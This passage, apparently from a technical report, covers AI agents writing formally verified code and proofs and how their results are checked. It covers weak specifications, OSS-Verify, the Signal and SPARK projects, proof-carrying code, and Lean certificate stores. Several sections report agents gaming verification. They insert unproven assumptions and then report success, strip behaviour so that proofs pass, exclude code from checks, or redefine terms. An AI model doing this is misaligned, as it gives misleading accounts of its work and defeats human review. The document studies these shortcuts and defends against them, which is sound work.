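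The example in the model's instructions had no postcondition either, so this does not mean that the model was cheating. The example listed expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof and tests only when the program runs. The check for the second measure is also crude because it only looks for names. It rejects a good postcondition that is written out in full without referring to anything in the specification, and it accepts a reference to a condition that is always true.

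Vempaty and colleagues tested the third measure in another experiment, using their own system, VCG. VCG rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification, so everything it delivers passes the first two measures. They ran its fully verified Rust programs on hidden tests. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) failed, and on the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

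The paper gives a simple example of how a wrong program can meet its specification. A function should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition refers to a condition called MaxCorrect, which requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 meets this condition, even for the list [5, 3, 7]. Some of the failures in the experiment may have causes other than weak specifications, such as errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

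The programs that passed the tests are more worrying for reuse. On VeriContest, 1,316 programs passed, all with accepted proofs, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also had preconditions and postconditions that passed the comparison with the benchmark's. The other 781 probably work for their first users, but a later user who reads only the specification may be unable to derive what they need from it, or may find that it excludes their inputs.

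The 535 successes are 7.79% of all attempts at the complete task on this part of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 had scored 5.51% there, but without VCG's rounds of repair.

### Testing a specification

A verifier accepts weak and narrow specifications, so people need other ways to find them. The most direct is the known-answer test, which runs the specification on inputs with known results. For example, if a search should return the first position of 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], its postcondition must accept 1 and reject 3. A postcondition is too strong if it rejects a right answer and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. Tests with legal inputs also reveal a precondition that is too narrow, because it rejects some of them.

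Specifications often cannot be run as written, because they contain statements like "for every i". Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that turns specifications into ordinary Rust code. Their tests include "hacks", inputs that competitors on Codeforces devised to break each other's programs. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that these tests caught.

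Xie and colleagues used a similar tool to convert 85% of their postconditions. They ran the converted postconditions on wrong outputs, and 60 accepted at least one, even though experts had already reviewed them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a value, or −1 for both if the value is missing, but its postcondition accepted −9 and −8.

Another method is to break the code on purpose and run the verifier again. If the verifier accepts the broken version, the specification probably doesn't cover the behaviour that changed. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automated this with 40 kinds of small change and applied it to 794 real Dafny programs. A manual check of some of the changes the verifier accepted found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code.

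Some changes don't affect what a program does, and a verifier is right to accept those. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) therefore also runs the original and changed versions to find an input on which they disagree. One of its examples computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, so Dafny accepted the change when the tool replaced the whole function with "result := 0". For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

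Serious projects have had the same problem. Silva and colleagues describe it in IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did. Other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the proof still succeeded.

Broken code exposes a missing requirement only if a person or tool makes the right change. A more systematic approach is to prove an expected consequence from the specification alone. One useful consequence is that the specification allows only one result for each input. Suppose the stronger binary search specification from the start of this section allowed two positions, i and a later position j. Since i is allowed, a[i] is at least as large as the key. Since j is allowed and i comes before it, a[i] is also smaller than the key. This is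 a contradiction, so only one result is allowed. The same proof fails for "any position that holds the key", since that specification allows 1, 2 and 3 in the array above.

Silva and colleagues' tool attempts this proof by calling a function twice on the same input and having Dafny try to prove that the results are equal, using only the function's specification and not its code. A contradictory precondition would make any such proof succeed, so the tool also has Dafny try to prove "false" and discards the result if that proof succeeds.

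They applied the tool to 3,910 functions from two collections, with extra work on those it could not settle automatically, and found that 3,323 of the specifications allowed more than one result. That isn't always a fault, because any position that holds the key may be enough for a caller, and a looser specification leaves more freedom to change the code. But many of these specifications had been labelled strong. Among single-function files in one collection, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were labelled wrongly.

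A specification can allow only one answer and still be wrong. For example, one that mistakenly requires the last position of the key passes the uniqueness test, and it would also pass any tests written by someone who had misread the task in the same way. Wang and colleagues had models write two versions of the specification for each of 3,037 LeetCode problems, one suited to proofs and one that a computer can run, and then tried to prove that the two agree. This exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed all tests and the model judges. An expert who read 300 of the problems found nine in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding, which a proof that they agree could not have revealed.

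Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of their 1,006 specifications. Tests with wrong outputs led to 60 of the corrections, and human review led to the other 72. One of those 72 concerned a puzzle about using up a supply of tomato and cheese slices in two kinds of burger. The specification said that if the program returns two numbers, a solution must exist. It did not say the reverse, so a program could satisfy it by returning nothing even when there was a solution. The two reviewers disagreed at first about whether this needed correcting, and then changed "if" to "if and only if".

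Reviews in the main phase of that project took about seven minutes per problem, which is practical when the median specification is 26 lines long. Reviewing a library's specification takes longer, because the reviewer also has to consider who else might call the library. In the `open`, `read` and `close` example, a reviewer who compared the harness with the documentation would have noticed that the harness never calls `read` twice, without having to find the faulty line.

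## What agents can prove and what a first proof costs

A certificate needs a proof as well as a written and reviewed specification. The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years. Reuse spreads the work of producing the first certificate over later users, so it saves less when that certificate takes little work. Several projects from 2026 show what agents now need to produce one. Their figures are hard to compare because some projects prove only that a program never crashes, while others prove that it computes what a published standard requires.

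### How OSS-Verify turns a fuzz test into a theorem

OSS-Verify, the project by Anthropic and Theorem, took libraries that already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software. Lim and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The pipeline compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Everything the program needs is inside it, so its behaviour depends only on its machine code, the processor and the operating system.
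2. During compilation, tools called sanitizers add checks that stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the C standard leaves undefined. Without them, a program can read past the end of a buffer and carry on.
3. A tool combines the machine code with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem that this program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
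4. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If the agent finds a real bug, the theorem is false. The agent then patches the library, the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

The last step makes it easy for the agent to cheat by removing useful behaviour, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised, logged and audited every patch. It also gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. If a patch changes the result only for inputs that used to crash the program, it has not removed anything useful.

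The agent finished proofs for 239 entry points (places where a fuzzer starts running a library) in 123 libraries. Each proof shows that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory error or failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever the data lie in memory. The models cover only single-threaded programs. The 64 MB limit is a setting, but raising it requires generating the theorem again and repeating the proof.

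Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, a harness may compress the input, decompress it, and fail an assertion if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails also proves that decompression restores the original input. A proof still covers only the calls its harness makes, the weakness that Lim and colleagues set out to fix.

The agent found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. In a side project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, matches the published description of the format, which is a much stronger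 claim than the absence of crashes.

OpenNET reports that a proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. The project's total of 180 million lines, mentioned earlier, averages about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points, so some proofs must be much longer than the typical one. Writing this much text takes many tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and bill a model's work, and Lim and colleagues list a lower token cost among the improvements the approach needs.

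They also list the reuse of proofs across shared dependencies. Suppose two libraries rely on the same compression code. Each library's harness compiles into a program with its own copy of that code, at different addresses and surrounded by different code, and each theorem is about one whole program. The second proof can use the first only if the agent stated its results about the compression code as a separate lemma that doesn't mention the rest of the program. OSS-Verify made first proofs much cheaper, but it proved 239 complete programs correct, so an agent that wants to call one of these libraries from new code would have to extract a reusable result first.

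### Signal's encryption, down to machine instructions

In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Security guarantees like these are harder to state than the absence of crashes. The proofs, written in Lean, are about the compiled machine code, because a coding error can undo the protection of a sound protocol design.

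*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Google DeepMind says such a task used to take expert teams years. Human experts decided what to prove, and agents running on the model Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs. Signal employees commented on the method.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a harness program for sessions and messages between two people, not all of libsignal, the library behind the Signal app. A developer who wants to use other parts of libsignal would need further proofs.

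Published counts of the project's Lean proof differ by a factor of two. Kohli and Chaudhuri give over three million lines, Schock over six million, and EconoTimes about 6.5 million. None of these counts includes Signal's own code. EconoTimes counts the lines the study generated, some of which the main result may not need.

Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. Lean could check the rest. If the codebase includes the proofs, that 1% is still more than 60,000 lines.

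As a test, Google DeepMind put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. Each time, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, since an agent may also fail because a proof is difficult. The results show that the specification is strong enough to rule out both bugs, though two known bugs are a small sample.

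### Security software with 49,280 proof obligations

Neither of those projects measured human hours in detail. Philipp (2026) did so in *The Prover Is the Judge* for part of a collection of 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language suited to formal proofs. The collection contains encryption functions, protocols for secure connections and a messaging client. Agents wrote the code, specifications and hints for the verifier, except for one hash map (a lookup table) that a person had written. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.8. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proof steps.

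SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, uses SMT solvers. All 49,280 proof obligations in the collection have proofs. The solvers could not prove a few of them, such as one about transposing an 8-by-8 grid of bits, so an agent proved those in Isabelle.

The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much has been proved. For most of the collection, the proofs rule out only run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading outside an array. The hash functions, the AES cipher, the key-exchange function X25519, the hash map and some parsers also have proofs that they compute the right results. The hash map makes up 2.3% of the code but 10% of the obligations, because proving that its results are right requires far more obligations than ruling out run-time errors.

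None of the connection protocols or the encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers has a proof of that kind. Their specifications are too weak for many later users. For example, a program may need one of these schemes to recover the right key, and a proof that the code never overflows does not establish that it will.

Philipp reports that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant scheme that two parties use to agree on a secret key. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a similar implementation and prove that it has no run-time errors. With agents, it took about six hours of supervision, which is 40 times less. Including further review and the time spent building the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls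 the comparison illustrative. It covers only one case, the developer who did the manual work was junior, and the specification was fairly weak in both versions.

Together, FrodoKEM, a related scheme called ML-KEM, and a prototype of the remote-login protocol SSH took 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model charges. After each project, the agent added what it had learned to a file of instructions on writing provable SPARK code, and the next project started from the improved file.

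The proofs excluded run-time errors, but other kinds of fault got past them:

| Fault | How it came to light | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme | Official test values for the larger versions | The proofs covered run-time errors, not the encoding |
| The SSH code combined the ingredients of its session keys in the wrong order | A connection to OpenSSH, an independent implementation | No specification mentioned the order |
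| In ML-KEM, the agent told the verifier to assume facts it could not prove, and then reported success | Human review | The verifier accepts explicit assumptions |

The SSH fault would have been easy to miss even in a test. The opening exchange with OpenSSH succeeded because it does not use the faulty keys, and the failure appeared only at the first encrypted packet. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both might have used the same wrong order and communicated without error.

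After the episode with ML-KEM, Philipp instructed the agent not to use assumptions to make a failing proof pass. The agent then excluded code from verification in many places. SPARK needs that option for things like network connections, so an automatic ban would not have worked and a person had to review each case. The proofs also did not cover timing, and a function that returns the right result can still reveal a secret through how long it takes. Philipp added two timing tools to the checks that the agent's code had to pass, but they provide test results rather than proofs.

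### Proof search with and without a given statement

Philipp's hours include two kinds of work, finding proofs and making sure that they are about the right thing. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested only the first. They used Iris, a large Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, where a single lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules, kept the statements, and had their system, Aria, write new proofs.

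Aria consists of a general coding agent, here Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and a program that submits each proof attempt to Rocq. If Rocq rejects the proof, the agent receives the error and the open goal, and tries again up to 30 times. Aria proved every lemma, 79.2% of them at the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or 321 seconds per lemma on average. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours.

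The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Aria had no access to the network or to older versions of the files, and Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the originals except where a lemma was trivial. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. Aria proved all of them, although the same ideas were available in Rocq.

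These results nearly settle whether an agent can prove well-chosen lemmas. But the developers of Iris had spent more than a decade choosing them, and the lemmas gave the agent its intermediate steps. Supplying smaller steps helps. When the Lean translation divided the material of 49 Rocq lemmas into 72 smaller ones, Aria's first-attempt success rate rose from 75.5% to 90.3%. An agent that starts with a program and a specification has to find the intermediate steps itself.

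In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent a description in ordinary language, and it built an interpreter, a program that imitates a processor, for 47 basic RISC-V instructions. The agent wrote the specifications, code and proofs in Rocq, and a tool translated the 1,859 lines of verified Rocq into 2,848 lines of C++. This took less than 30 minutes, and nobody intervened after supplying the requirements. The interpreter passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on random inputs without crashing.

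One of the instructions, JALR, stores a return address and jumps to a new address, which it computes by adding an offset to the number in a register and setting the lowest bit of the sum to 0. If the register holds 1,000 and the offset is 5, the sum is 1,005 and the program continues at address 1,004. If the instruction is at address 200, the return address is 204. The agent's specification covers both addresses and requires all other registers and the memory to stay unchanged.

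With no human review, nothing guarantees that such a specification matches the RISC-V manual. The property about the new address uses the same helper functions as the code, so if the helper that prepares the offset were wrong, both would be wrong in the same way and the proof would still succeed. A language model also wrote the 265 tests, so they could share a misreading of the manual with the specification. Producing a certificate this way takes half an hour of machine time, but a later user would have to do the review that the first user skipped.

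The same agent did not finish within 30 minutes when it used Dafny. Fang and Xiong attribute this to feedback, since Rocq displays the goal that remains after a failed step, while Dafny's solver often just timed out. Dafny did better in the comparison of 77 textbook algorithms described earlier. Which tool takes less effort probably depends on the task and on how the agent works, though Fang and Xiong's test had only one run per tool.

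### Cheaper proofs and the cost of review

The clearest figures on how quickly proof search is getting cheaper come from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust code for it, including some experimental additions, in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026). Agents wrote 125,000 lines of the proofs. Verifying code from scratch cost a few dollars per line of Rust on average, with large differences between algorithms. At three dollars a line, verifying all 16,700 lines would cost about $50,000.

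Ho and colleagues also gave successive models seven hard proofs, each of which would have taken a person hours. Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and 2.5 times cheaper, and it was the only model tested that completed each of the seven in a single session. The next version, Opus 5.5, costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). If that also holds for proofs, the same proofs would cost about a quarter as much with Opus 5.5 as with Opus 4.8.

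Human review has not sped up at that rate. Early in the SymCrypt project, verifying one part of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people needed a few days to review the result. If review takes three days, the total is ten days, and an agent twice as fast would cut it to six and a half. Even if the agent took no time, the review would still take three days.

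Those days are spent comparing the specification with the published standard and reading the main theorems. Ho and colleagues found that models still try to cheat by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal, so someone has to check each statement, but not the proofs or loop invariants.

A theorem can be much easier to read than the code it describes. One function in an existing implementation of FrodoKEM compares two lists of numbers so that the receiver can detect a manipulated message. According to its theorem, for lists of equal length, the function returns 255 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The code avoids an ordinary comparison, whose timing could reveal secrets. Instead, it collects all differing bits in a number d, subtracts 1, drops the lowest 8 bits when it should drop 16, and returns the lowest 8 bits of the rest. For the lists [0] and [65535], d is 65535. Subtracting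 1 and dropping 8 bits leaves 255, so the function reports that these different lists are identical. A reviewer could easily overlook the 8, but the theorem is false for this code, so no proof of it exists.

Having agents write proofs can also make review easier. Ho and colleagues write their specifications to match the standard line by line, even where a different form would be simpler to prove, and let agents do the additional proof work. Where the standard has a loop, so does the specification, and a separate theorem relates the loop to a more convenient form.

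When a proof took years, a stored certificate mainly saved later users the work of proving the component again. An agent can now often redo the proof for a few dollars a line, but it cannot replace the days that experts spent comparing the specification with the standard.

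## Checking code and proofs from an agent that is not trusted

Suppose an agent sends back code with a proof that it meets a specification experts have agreed on. The agent may have made a mistake or taken a shortcut, and finding out by hand could mean reading thousands of lines of proof. Operating system researchers had a similar problem with human programmers in the 1990s. Some applications run faster if part of their code runs inside the kernel, but one bad memory access there can crash the machine or expose another user's data. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that a kernel could accept such code from anyone who also sends a proof that it is safe. They called this proof-carrying code.

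### How proof-carrying code works

The code consumer, here the kernel, wants to run a program from a code producer it doesn't trust. They proceed as follows:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition that the consumer will establish before running the code, a set of proof rules, and a program called a verification-condition generator. It can also contain a postcondition.
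2. The producer runs the generator on its machine code. The result is a verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula by any method it likes and sends the code and proof together.
4. The consumer runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received. A small checker then decides whether the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the consumer can run the code any number of times without further checks.

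Because the consumer computes the formula itself, the producer cannot substitute an easier one.

The generator works backwards from the return instruction, where the condition is the postcondition. A memory read adds the requirement that its address is readable, and a memory write adds the requirement that its address is writable. For arithmetic, the generator adds no requirement but replaces the changed register in the condition with the expression that the instruction computes. At a branch, it produces one condition for each outcome, and the proof of each may assume that outcome.

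### The packet filter

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small functions that the kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy lets a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. All branches must go forward, so every filter finishes. A filter also must not modify certain registers.

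The kernel puts the packet's address in register r1 and its length in r2. It guarantees that r2 is at least 64, the minimum length of an Ethernet packet. The precondition also states that address r1 + i is readable for every i that is a multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ i < r2. The processor reads eight bytes at a time from such addresses.

Here is a simplified filter that accepts all packets of the internet protocol, IP:

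```
r4 := the 8 bytes at address r1 + 8
r4 := bytes 12 and 13 of the packet, taken from r4
r0 := 1 if r4 is the code for IP, otherwise 0
return r0
```

Only the first line accesses memory, so the verification condition is that the precondition implies that r1 + 8 is readable. The proof takes i = 8, which is a multiple of 8 and less than r2 because r2 is at least 64.

Suppose a hostile producer changes the 8 in the first line to 64, hoping to read data beyond the end of a short packet. The consumer's generator now requires a proof that r1 + 64 is readable. The old proof is about a different address, so the checker rejects it. The producer can't write a new proof, because the precondition does not guarantee that the address is readable when the packet is exactly 64 bytes long.

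However, if the producer changes the code for IP in the third line, the verification condition stays the same. The old proof is still valid, so the consumer accepts a filter that picks the wrong packets.

Some filters need a check while they run. To find the destination port in a TCP packet, a filter has to compute the port's position from a header length stored in the packet. Necula and Lee's formula can give a position as high as 76, but the packet may have only 64 bytes. The filter therefore has to compare the position with the packet length in r2 before it reads, and the proof can then use the result.

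They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175 MHz computer:

| The filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof, in bytes | Time to check, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP and ARP (address lookup) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

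The proofs were about three times as large as the code. When the prover needed no human help, generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it.

The usual way to run a filter safely was to interpret it and check every memory access, which made it about ten times slower. The filters with proofs were also about 25% faster than filters made safe by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. For the TCP filter, the time saved in running it made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with a version in the safe language Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network in the test carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets would take less than half a minute.

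Programs with loops are harder because the producer has to supply an invariant for each loop. The consumer does not have to trust these invariants, since the proof fails if one is wrong. Necula and Lee wrote the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version, and checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds.

### What a hostile producer can still do

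Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) called the method "intrinsically safe". Tampering with the code or proof either makes the check fail or leaves code that still obeys the policy. A digital signature gives weaker protection because it only identifies who produced the code, and even trusted people make mistakes. Necula used the same proof checker for packet filters and for extensions to the programming language ML, changing only the rules he gave it.

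The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. The postcondition in the packet filter policy was "true", so a filter that rejected every packet would pass. The processor model also left out timing and the cache, so a proof does not rule out timing leaks.

A consumer can publish a stricter policy, such as one that requires code to release a lock before returning, or one whose postcondition completely specifies the result. A single policy about memory covered all four packet filters, but a complete specification applies to only one component, so a consumer who wants correct results has to write and review a separate one for each kind of component.

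### Foundational proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C, but the consumer also had to trust the generator and the proof rules. Appel pointed out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) that the generator in one later system had 23,000 lines of C. A bug there could produce the wrong formula, and the checker would accept the producer's proof of it even if the code was unsafe. In most systems the proof rules also assumed a particular type system, a set of rules about which kind of value each register or memory cell holds. People had proved such rules sound only on paper.

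Appel's version removes the generator and the built-in typing rules from the trusted base. The consumer instead defines in logic what each machine instruction does, as a relation between the registers and memory before and after it runs. A read from a forbidden address has no "after" state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state, wherever in memory the program starts.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, show what the theorem looks like for a tiny program:

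safe(8420; 2837; 2938; 2384)

The four numbers are the program's machine instructions, so the theorem contains the code it is about. The producer may still reason with types or work backwards through the program, but must prove from basic logic that each method is valid.

With this approach, the trusted base was less than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 in an earlier proof-carrying system for Java. Most of it, 1,865 lines, was the logic and the definitions of "safe", mainly a description of the SPARC processor. The consumer has to trust every definition used in the theorem's statement, because a wrong one changes what the theorem means. The consumer doesn't have to trust definitions that appear only inside the proof, since the checker examines every use of them.

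A smaller trusted base requires longer and harder proofs from the producer. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the project began in 1999 and by 2005 could compile ML programs to SPARC code with machine-checked proofs of memory safety. Necula's later textbook chapter, *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a system with a larger verifier as somewhat less trustworthy but easier for the producer, and notes that it had handled very large programs.

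AI agents make the foundational approach more attractive because the extra work falls on the producer, as it did in OSS-Verify.

### Proofs for code completions and single answers

In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) applied proof-carrying code to code completions, which a language model suggests while somebody is programming. The user chooses a safety property once, such as "no file path contains `..`", and it applies to every later completion, so the user never has to write a specification for a particular task.

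The property becomes a precondition on the functions that access the file system, such as those that join paths or open files. A completion must satisfy the precondition wherever it calls one of these functions. Dafny can check each call separately, even if the rest of the program is unfinished.

In one case study, GPT-4 had to write a function that appends a file name to `/home/user/documents/`. Its Python version simply joined the two, so the name `../../etc/passwd` would lead to a file outside the folder. The Dafny version passed on the first attempt, using about 3,350 tokens and costing 11 cents. This shows the approach can work, but the study covered only one task, and people had translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand.

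GPT-4 met the requirement by adding preconditions to its own function. This is legitimate, but the caller then has to rule out names containing `..`, and nothing forces ordinary unverified code to do so. Kamran and colleagues also checked that the added preconditions did not contradict each other.

OSS-Verify later used the same economy on a much larger scale, with the absence of crashes as its one property.

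*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) attaches a proof to a single answer from an AI system instead of to a program. An authority publishes a rule that a computer can evaluate, for example how to calculate income tax from signed documents. The AI system returns the tax due with a proof that this amount follows from the documents under the rule. The recipient checks the proof with an independent validator.

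Before acting on the answer, the recipient also records a cryptographic commitment in an append-only ledger. The commitment covers the query, specification, answer, proof, validator version and time. The proof can stay private until an audit, when the commitment prevents anyone from replacing it. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving vehicle rules and recommendation transparency. Their method does not establish that the rule is right or that the inputs are genuine, so a false income statement can still lead to a valid proof.

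A proof about a tax program covers every taxpayer whose data meet the program's precondition, while a proof about one taxpayer's answer is of little use to the next. A proof about a single answer is still useful when a language model produces the answer directly and nobody can verify the model.

### Agents that take shortcuts

Agents have often tried to satisfy weak checks without doing the work. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) measured this in *VeruSAGE-Bench* on 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust and verified with Verus. They gave the agents a checker for disallowed shortcuts. It looks for commands such as `assume` and `admit`, which make Verus accept a fact without proof; functions marked `external_body`, whose code Verus skips; new axioms; and changes to the specification or the executable code.

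Without the checker, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. When the instructions told the agents to run the checker before finishing, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model. Most of the remaining cases occurred when a model could not find a proof. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but Verus still has the commands that make such shortcuts possible.

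The checker sometimes rejects a correct proof, and a changed specification is not always an attempt to cheat. In an unfinished file from the Atmosphere operating system, Sonnet 4.5 reported that five lemmas needed different specifications, and human experts agreed about all five. According to one lemma, removing the first element of a sequence leaves a sequence that does not contain that element, which is false for [1, 1]. An agent therefore needs a way to propose a different specification, and a reviewer should decide whether to adopt it.

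### What it means that Lean accepted a proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. It recommends stricter checks for these than for a colleague's work.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains some of the reasons in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His first example is a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The definition compiles anyway, because Lean accepts any well-formed statement, even a false one, and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

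A more common problem is a correct proof of a different statement from the one intended. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of the mathematical results it published in October 2026. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Reading the statement can also take a long time. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The meaning of the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A specification of a large software system could depend on a similar amount of material, including a model of the processor.

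### Admitting a component to a shared store

A shared store of verified components needs a fixed procedure for deciding what to admit. For Lean, a tool called Comparator automates much of this procedure. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, made it for problems where one party states a theorem and another supplies the proof. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (December 2025), Rute described it as "at best, a beta version". The details below come from *Comparator*, the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry.

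Suppose an agent submits a binary search that returns the first position at or after a key, with code and proof both written in Lean. The store could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the agreed statement before opening the submission. In Comparator, this is a "challenge" file that contains the theorem and its definitions, with "sorry" in place of the proof. The store must control this file and everything it imports.
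2. Rebuild the submission from source in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change. Building a Lean proof can run arbitrary code, which might delete files or alter the challenge. For the same reason, nobody should compile the submission on that machine beforehand.
3. Compare the proved statement with the agreed one, including every definition it uses. Otherwise, an agent could redefine "sorted" so that no array is sorted. The theorem would look the same and be trivially true.
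4. List the axioms the proof depends on, and reject any that the store has not approved. Comparator's sample settings allow three standard ones. Unfinished steps also show up here, because Lean treats "sorry" as an axoim, even when it is hidden in a lemma that the main proof uses.
5. Replay the proof in Lean's kernel and in a second, independent one. Comparator can use a kernel called nanoda for this. Checkers have bugs too, and an invalid proof then gets through only if both kernels accept it.
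6. Make sure that the code that runs is the code in the theorem. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiler use a different function from the one in the proof. Reservoir's page on SafeVerify, another checking tool, recommends searching the source for such attributes because SafeVerify itself does not catch them.
7. Bind the certificate to the code with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The store records hashes of the code, specification, environment assumptions and proof, together with the versions of the compiler and checkers.

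The search function needs extra attention because the agent wrote it. Comparator calls a definition that the submitter fills in a "definition hole". Comparator can check the function's name, type and axioms, but its documentation says another reviewer must always examine such a solution.

In the documentation's example, a submitter is supposed to settle the Riemann hypothesis by filling in "true" or "false", but could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. A similar trick works for binary search. One of Lean's three standard axioms lets an agent define the result as "some position that satisfies the postcondition" and prove a true theorem about it without giving any way to find that position. Lean cannot compile such a definition, so the problem would show up when the store tried to run the function.

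Dafny and Verus components usually come without a finished proof to replay, so the store has to rerun the verifier on the original code and specification with only the agent's proof annotations added. This makes it especially important to search for disallowed shortcuts, as Yang and colleagues do. The store has to run this search itself, because an agent's report that the code passed is not evidence.

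The hash lets a later agent confirm that its copy is the code the store checked. A Lean theorem usually refers to a function by name, and another file may define a different function with that name, whereas in foundational proof-carrying code the theorem itself contains the machine instructions. If somebody later finds a bug in a checker, the store can use the recorded versions to find every certificate that relied on it and check those components again.

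Ideally, every user would also replay the proof. For a packet filter, checking the proof took at most 2.35 milliseconds and 25 kilobytes of memory. But when Buzzard tried to build Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Few users of a software library have such a machine, so for very large proofs most will have to accept the store's signature as evidence that the check succeeded, which makes the store part of their trusted base.

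## Turning finished proofs into a library

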